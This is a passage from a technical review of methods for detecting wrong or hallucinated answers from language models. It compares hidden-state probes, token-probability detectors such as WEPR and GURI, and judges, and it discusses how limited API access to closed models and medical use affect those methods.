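| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447–0.0751) |
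| Llama, multiple choice, full response in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264–0.0515) |

Hidden states alone did much better on recall than on multiple choice, but they added far less to the output baseline on recall, mainly because that baseline was already near the ceiling. Qwen's was 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could have improved on it by only 0.0111. Most of the baseline score came from the identifiers, which alone scored 0.9826. Qwen's 693 faulty responses contain only 238 different invented identifiers, and the same identifier can appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier with labels can work much like a list of known fakes.

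The two tasks look much more alike when each gain is divided by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Hidden states closed about 14% of that gap on recall for both models. On multiple choice, they closed 16% for Qwen and, with the full response in the baseline, 17% for Llama. These shares are rough, and the interval for Qwen on recall runs from 5% to 25%. The researchers also divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on each in turn. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029, or 15% of the gap, but this test also changed the labels and the hidden states.

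The baseline has to include the model's full response, as the last row of the table shows. Llama usually explained its choice, with a median response of 886 characters, but the original text block contained only the option it chose. Adding the explanation cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039, so about a third of what hidden states seemed to contribute was also available in the text. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, and its gain hardly changed.

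### A stronger baseline than most detectors

The output baseline trained on about 80% of the labelled answers in each round and used token probabilities. This gave it an advantage over typical black-box detectors such as SelfCheckGPT, which needs neither labels nor token probabilities. A detector that uses hidden states could therefore beat an ordinary black-box detector by much more than 0.03 or 0.04, but some of that gain would come from the labels and the probabilities.

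When Li, Ma and Wang removed the generation and sampling block, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The combined detector still got worse, falling from 0.849 to 0.825. A study that used only the weaker baseline would make the gain look almost nine times as large. The 0.257 figure is probably too high even for a tester without token probabilities, because the removed block also included agreement between samples, which can be measured from text alone.

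The generation and sampling block alone scored 0.826 for Qwen, slightly more than the full baseline of all five blocks. Measured against that block alone, the gain is 0.023. Replacing the logistic regression on hidden states with a small neural network reduced Qwen's multiple-choice gain to 0.0045, with an interval that includes zero.

Hidden states can also be a useful substitute for output information. On multiple choice, they matched or beat the full output baseline for both models, using one response per question instead of the baseline's six. A tester who already runs the model could use them to avoid sampling extra responses, even if they add little once those responses are available.

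The experiment covers one field and two fairly small models, so the size of the gain on general trivia is still unknown. Two studies of smaller models suggest that the gain varies a good deal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and topic. For Qwen3 1.7B on a new set of factual questions, the probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA and TriviaQA, the margin was 21 to 25 points. Kazei notes that Llama's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have made information about correctness easier for a probe to detect. But the baseline didn't use token probabilities or sampled answers, and a classifier that did might close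 some of the gap.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did include output signals. On GSM8K, adding hidden states to answer length and token confidence raised AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797 for a 2.6-billion-parameter model. A later check showed that many of the "wrong" answers were solutions cut off by the token limit. On a logic task, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. When the baseline included question difficulty, the gain on a second set of questions was about 0.05, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the probe also ranked the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs. However, a fine-tuned language model that read only the text did about as well.

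### Which tokens the model was choosing between

Most detectors based on token probabilities ignore which tokens the probabilities belong to. A model describing a crater might give "big" a probability of 0.6 and "small" 0.4 as the next word, or it might give "big" 0.6 and "huge" 0.4. The numbers are identical, but the model is undecided between opposite claims in the first case and between words with much the same meaning in the second.

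*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (2025) introduced LOS-Net, a detector that uses only token probabilities. At each position, it takes the probabilities of the most likely tokens and of the chosen token, and a small transformer trained on labelled answers turns the whole sequence into a score. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) added the identities of the ten most likely tokens. Their detector, GURI, represents each token by a fixed series of random numbers that identifies the token but contains no information about its meaning.

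GURI beat LOS-Net in all nine combinations of three open models and three question-answering datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.791, compared with 0.721 for LOS-Net, and the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.12. On GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not available, GURI averaged 0.718 and LOS-Net 0.674, although GURI did slightly worse on TriviaQA.

The crater example suggests that GURI learns which alternatives conflict, but it might also learn which subjects the model gets wrong. Random codes did at least as well as codes from a language model's embeddings, so GURI does not seem to need codes that mark words like "big" and "huge" as similar. Keeping only the identities of tokens the model did not choose worked as well as keeping all of them, which shows that the alternatives are informative. But a list of alternative film titles also reveals that the question is about films. A text-only classifier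 trained on the same labels would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The transfer results fit a mixture of both. When the detectors were trained on HotpotQA and tested on TriviaQA, or the reverse, GURI kept an average lead of 0.04 over LOS-Net. When they were transferred between either of these and the dataset with supplied passages, both scored about 0.53. The labels are another weakness, because any response that contained the reference string counted as correct. The open models also had to continue to 100 tokens, even after finishing their answers, so a response could count as correct because of a match in the extra text.

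Goldshtein and colleagues did not test a hidden-state probe, so their results don't show how much of the remaining gap GURI closes. The results do show that LOS-Net is too weak a baseline for measuring what hidden states add. If a probe beat LOS-Net by 0.07, token identities alone might explain the whole lead.

### Where a probe reads, and how far it transfers

Only a few tokens in a reply make up the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find these tokens and then applied each detector to them. The table gives AUROC for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

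| Detector | TriviaQA, Mistral | TriviaQA, Llama | Maths, Mistral | Maths, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token score, whole reply | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Lowest token score, answer words | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the answer words | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On TriviaQA, the best probe beat the average token score by 0.25 for Mistral and 0.17 for Llama. It beat the lowest token score on the answer words by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. More than half of the probe's apparent advantage therefore depended on the choice of output score, and neither output score had been trained on labels.

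Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat the lowest token score on the answer words, which needs no training. The comparison favored the probes because it also counted signals that pointed in the wrong direction on the new dataset. Probes transferred successfully mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts for TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

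One of their experiments is better evidence that hidden states contain extra information. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. On some groups of TriviaQA questions where the model had no preference for the right answer, or usually gave a wrong one, the probe's choice was right 30 to 40 percentage points more often than the usual answer. Choosing the most common answer could not have produced this result. The study compared the probe with the model's single best attempt, a random choice and a majority vote, but not with a classifier trained on the text or the token probabilities.

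*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases in which the model's own verdict on an answer was wrong, and finds that probes often followed the verdict rather than the truth. The part of the signal that transferred between maths and factual recall also tracked the verdict. That would explain some of the overlap with output information, since a tester can get the verdict by asking the model for it. It also suggests that hidden states are of limited help in detecting wrong answers that the model would confidently judge correct.

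### Reading another model's hidden states

If a model's hidden states contain information about its errors that other models' states lack, a probe should work best on the model that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, a separate "observer" model reads the supplied passage, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. A logistic regression on the observer's middle-layer states predicts whether the passage supports the answer.

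After training on 15,090 annotated responses from RAGTruth, the probes had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on the test responses, depending on which of four observers they used. The test responses came from six models, including GPT-4, so the method also works on models whose internals are closed. Removing one model's responses from the training data changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02. Pooling the six models inflates these figures somewhat, because some make many more errors than others. For the best observer, the AUROC within each model averaged 0.857.

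When the same observers were asked whether any part of the response lacked support, their probability of "Yes" scored only 0.418 to 0.728. The gap between this method and the probe may reflect supervision as well as internal access, because the probe had thousands of labels while the observers were asked with a single untuned prompt.

This result shows that detecting unsupported answers doesn't require the hidden states of the model that wrote them. It is much weaker evidence about facts recalled from memory, because a supplied passage gives the observer all the information needed to check the answer. The study also didn't test a probe on the original model's states, so any loss in detection performance from using an observer instead is unknown.

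In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would correctly answer questions that came without a passage. The probes used either the model's own hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage. One reason is that the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe on either model's states could rely on difficulties common to both.

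The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage over other models' states, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other model and a perfect score. They had no such advantage in maths. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model, the factual gains for the three main models were 0.015 to 0.034. The reported percentages imply that the factual probes still scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. A model's hidden states therefore seem to contain some private information about its upcoming factual errors, but the signal is weak. The probes read only the question, so hidden states from the answer might contain more.

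### Access, labels and the choice of baseline

Training on labelled answers can improve a detector that doesn't use hidden states. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to read MMLU questions and answers and predict which answers were right. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) without training had an AUROC of 0.807. Training on labelled answers from the same Llama model raised it to 0.857, and adding labelled answers from seven other models raised it to 0.890. For answers from Gemma 3 27B, the corresponding scores were 0.707, 0.811 and 0.865.

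The same study found no benefit from having a model predict its own success. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B were about equally good at predicting each other's results from the question alone. When they were also given the answers, Qwen was better at judging Llama's answers than Llama was, probably because Qwen had more of the relevant knowledge.

The choice of classifier can matter as much as the signal it learns from. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) looked for unsupported words in RAGTruth using text features, an entailment model and a small outside language model. A logistic regression that scored each word separately reached 0.730, and a network that read the whole sequence reached 0.840. On a subset of the data, the same change raised a detector based on a stand-in model's attention from 0.73 to 0.838. The kind of access made almost no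 difference here, but the test did not include the original model's hidden states.

For a tester who already has labels and token probabilities, the best current estimate is that hidden states add about 0.03 to 0.04 AUROC on multiple-choice questions, and almost nothing when most errors can already be identified from the output. Training on labels added 0.05 to 0.10 in the MMLU experiment. The choice of baseline can matter more than either, since changing it raised the measured gain from 0.03 to 0.26 for the same hidden states. These figures come from different questions and models, so they can't be combined to break down any one probe's score. Doing that would require an experiment on ordinary trivia questions that compares detectors with and without hidden states, and with and without labels, on the same answers.

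## Closed models and professional use

Most companies and professionals use language models through a provider's API, which does not expose hidden states. Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. In late 2026, several of the most capable closed models return only text, so a tester has to compare repeated answers, ask the model to state its confidence, or use a judge.

### What the providers return

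OpenAI's API can return log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, though it sometimes returns fewer than requested, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. This option does not work when the model reasons before it answers. According to *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the request for log probabilities, along with any temperature setting, unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide, do not. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also states that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

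A documented option may fail in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models from the GPT-5 series. All four returned the probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned five candidate tokens per position, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when the user asked for two or more. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to work with 20 candidates. A tester who has only the chosen tokens' probabilities can compute perplexity but not token entropy.

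Google introduced token probabilities on its Vertex AI cloud service in 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. It seems to have withdrawn them from later models. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still describes an option to return probabilities for 1 to 20 candidate tokens and lists no exceptions. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that neither of these models returned probabilities, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply on Google's forum said this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. A second thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message that rejects the option for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The same request had worked for the user until that day, so a detector that relied on these probabilities would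 have suddenly stopped working. Neither thread covers Gemini 4.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis) lists Anthropic's Claude with GPT and Gemini as models whose APIs give no access to logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities. The review doesn't mention that some GPT and Gemini models did return log probabilities, so its listing is weak evidence about Claude. An operator should plan for text-only access and check Anthropic's current documentation.

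| Model and setting | Token probabilities | Detectors available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Repeated answers, stated confidence, judges |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | Up to 20 candidates per token | The same, plus perplexity, P(True), approximate token entropy and detectors trained on probabilities |
| The same three models, reasoning on | None | Repeated answers, stated confidence, judges |
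| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 candidates per token | As for GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3 series | None, according to forum posts | Repeated answers, stated confidence, judges |
| Claude | Probably none | Repeated answers, stated confidence, judges |

An operator who wants token probabilities from a GPT-6 model has to turn reasoning off, which may reduce accuracy by more than the detector can recover. If the error rate rises from 5% to 10% without reasoning, the detector has to catch more than half of the errors for the remaining answers to be as reliable as those from the model with reasoning and no detector. Probabilities from a reasoning model would be less useful, because a model that has written out its reasoning usually assigns its final answer a probability close to 1.

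Testers can still use sampling under these restrictions, since repeated requests at the default settings can give different answers, but they have less control. Firebase's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a guide to configuring Gemini models, lists temperature, top-p and the number of candidate answers as unsupported on the latest general-use models. Without a temperature setting, testers can't produce the low-temperature "best attempt" that Farquhar and colleagues scored. The user then sees a random sample, which may not be the most common answer, so the share of samples that agree with it is probably a better score than semantic entropy.

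Sampling is also more expensive without the candidate setting when the prompt is long. Google Cloud charges for the input only once when a single request returns several candidates. Ten separate requests about a 5,000-token document use 50,000 input tokens instead of 5,000, before any discount for cached text.

### A detector for the top candidates

When an API returns probabilities for a few candidates per token, a tester can get a useful score from a single answer. Charles Moslonka and colleagues designed a detector for this situation in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. They call the setting black-box because the API hides the full distribution, the hidden states and the model's architecture. The detector still needs token probabilities, so it can't run on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't provide them.

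For each position j in the answer, the detector takes the K most likely tokens and computes how much each one contributes to the entropy:

$$s_{k,j}=-p_{k,j}\log_2 p_{k,j}$$

Here p is the probability of the token ranked k at that position. The entropy production rate (EPR) sums the contributions at each position and averages these sums over the answer. It is the mean token entropy computed from only the top candidates, and it needs no labels.

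The trained version, called WEPR, keeps the ranks separate. For each rank, it records the average contribution over the answer and the largest contribution at any position. With 15 candidates, this gives 30 numbers, and a logistic regression learns a weight for each from labelled answers.

The largest contributions let WEPR detect uncertainty about a word however many filler words surround it. Suppose a model writes "Fado is the national music of Portugal" and gives every word a probability of 1 except the last, where "Portugal" and "Spain" each have a probability of 0.5. Counting each word as one token, the entropy is 1 bit at the last word and 0 elsewhere, so EPR is 1/7, or 0.14. For the one-word answer "Portugal", EPR would be 1. The largest contribution at each of the top two ranks is 0.5 for both answers.

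Ignoring the less likely tokens usually has little effect on the measured entropy. In 180,000 tokens written by Mistral Small, the ten most likely candidates left out less than 0.0001 of the probability at the median position. The researchers limited sampling to 50 candidates, and by their formula the missing entropy is then at most 0.002 bits. But most positions in an answer are easy to predict, and the uncertain ones matter more to a detector. If the top ten leave out 10% of the probability, the missing entropy could be as much as 0.86 bits. On Falcon 3 10B, AUROC stopped improving at about eight to ten candidates, which is better evidence that ten are enough.

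Moslonka and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. They trained WEPR on TriviaQA, keeping all answers to a question in the same split. They then applied it without retraining to WebQuestions, another set of short factual questions, and to questions about a company's annual report. Gemma 3 12B labelled the trivia answers. Fifteen graduate students and researchers checked 1,333 of its labels and agreed with 95.7%. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models. HalluDetect is an earlier detector that also learns from the probabilities of a single answer.

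| Detector | Labels used | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | No | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| EPR | No | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| HalluDetect | Yes | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| WEPR | Yes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

WEPR beat HalluDetect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but often by very little. Training raised AUROC over EPR by 0.07 on TriviaQA and by 0.04 on WebQuestions, so much of the benefit carried over to new questions. All four detectors did much worse on WebQuestions, so a tester who saw only the TriviaQA scores would have expected too much.

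SelfCheckGPT's scores here are for the version that compares embeddings. The version that looks for contradictions did much better in *OpenHalDet*, so these results don't show that scoring one answer from its probabilities is generally better than comparing ten samples. WEPR is much faster, though, taking about 80 microseconds per score once the answer exists, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT.

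The study's main gap is that it tested no closed models, only open ones with simulated API access. Moslonka and colleagues state that larger models and commercial ones such as GPT-5 remain to be tested. They also found that the detector sometimes flags uncertainty about phrasing, especially at the start of an answer, and they expect it to miss confident errors.

### Finance and medicine

The annual-report test is closer to professional work than trivia is, but it measures only whether a detector can recognise answers written without the relevant pages, which is narrower than accuracy. The researchers wrote 50 questions about one 81-page report and had each model answer with and without those pages. If the labels depended only on whether the pages were present, a correct answer from memory would count as a hallucination, and a misread figure, which would worry an analyst more, would count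 as sound.

With 50 answers of each kind, an AUROC of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.07, which doesn't account for differences between companies' reports. The result is also not independent, because Moslonka and three colleagues created the detector, the test questions and the collection of reports, and they work partly for the consultancy Artefact and the investment firm Ardian. They released their code, so others can repeat the test.

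General benchmarks offer only indirect evidence about medical use. The BioASQ questions that Farquhar and colleagues used cover facts from the biomedical literature and do not describe patients. A clinical answer depends on the patient's age, history and other drugs, and omissions can cause harm. If a model omits the same warning from all ten samples, a detector that relies on disagreement between samples will miss the omission. We should therefore expect BioASQ scores to overstate how well such detectors work on clinical advice, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

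AUROC is also a poor summary for clinical use because it treats a wrong publication date and a wrong dose as equal errors. A more useful test would have clinicians label each answer for correctness and possible harm. It would then measure how many harmful answers the detector missed and how many correct answers it withheld at the hospital's planned threshold.

Only a field study can show whether a detector makes professional work safer, because that depends on how users respond to its warnings. Users who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings, and others may trust an answer simply because it carries no warning. A field study could, for example, give warnings to some clinicians and not to others, then count the harmful errors that get through in each group. The *Nature* study, *OpenHalDet* and the *UQLM* experiments all scored stored answers, so none of them links a detector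 to fewer harmful errors. Moslonka and colleagues asked people from their own laboratory to rate their detector's output, and a majority of raters found it acceptable in 78% of cases, but this measures researchers' approval rather than whether users make fewer mistakes.

### Which methods researchers have studied

Limited access to the internals of commercial models has probably shaped the research as well. Bestetti and colleagues searched four databases in October 2025 and kept 50 of the 748 papers they found, all published between 2023 and 2025. They counted 34 methods that need only text and 16 that need token probabilities or internal states. They suggest that researchers favoured text because the most capable models are closed.

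Of those 16 methods, six use internal states, three use token probabilities alone, and seven combine several signals. Few of the 50 were therefore designed for an API that returns only probabilities. The counts are approximate because one person did the screening and one method appears in both the text-only and the internal-access tables.

Of the 50 methods, 17 use an LLM judge as a main component, and 11 of those 17 give the judge no outside source. Eleven of the 50 methods check claims against sources such as Wikipedia or web search. These methods can catch repeated errors, but only on subjects the sources cover, and the sources often lack recent or specialised professional knowledge.

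Bestetti and colleagues excluded methods restricted to one field, so their review can't show how much work exists on medicine, law or finance. They also excluded methods that require supplied documents, which many professional systems use, and tests in languages other than English. The studies of general methods in the review used so many different benchmarks that their scores are hard to compare, and eight relied on HaluEval and its supplied answers.

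### From older models to the strongest ones

Stronger models usually make fewer errors on the same questions, so a larger share of a detector's warnings will be false alarms even if the detector works as well as before. The detector may also catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose an operator sets a threshold on a model that gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the detector flags 140 of the wrong answers and 160 of the right ones. A newer model gets 50 wrong and varies its answers less, so the same threshold flags 20 wrong answers and 57 right ones.

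| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a detector | 20% | 5% |
| Share of wrong answers flagged | 70% | 40% |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 47% | 26% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 8.6% | 3.3% |

The detector is worse on the newer model in both respects, but the unflagged answers are less likely to be wrong because the model itself has improved. The detector is still worth running if finding 20 errors justifies checking 77 answers. Error rates in practice may fall less than in this example, because people tend to give stronger models harder questions.

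These numbers are invented, but some measurements show a similar pattern. Larger models had lower uncertainty scores in the tests by Ou and colleagues, and semantic entropy did much worse on GPT-5.4 than on the open models in the *Nature* study, although the questions and the grouping method also differed. Self-assessment may remain more reliable, since P(True) improved with model size, but this is a guess for the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

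A threshold can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. In May 2026, OpenAI released "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and it replaced the underlying model in June, August and October. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 models for production, but those can change too. In September it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

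When the model changes, an operator needs newly labelled answers to check whether the old threshold still works, and a more accurate model requires more of them. If 2% of answers are wrong, it takes about 2,500 labelled answers to find 50 errors. If the detector catches 70% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is still about ±13 percentage points. The sample has to include unflagged answers, since the missed errors are among them. Between these checks, the operator can track the share of answers that the detector flags, which requires no labels. A sudden change in that share is a good reason to test the threshold again, although a steady share doesn't prove that the detector is still catching the same errors.
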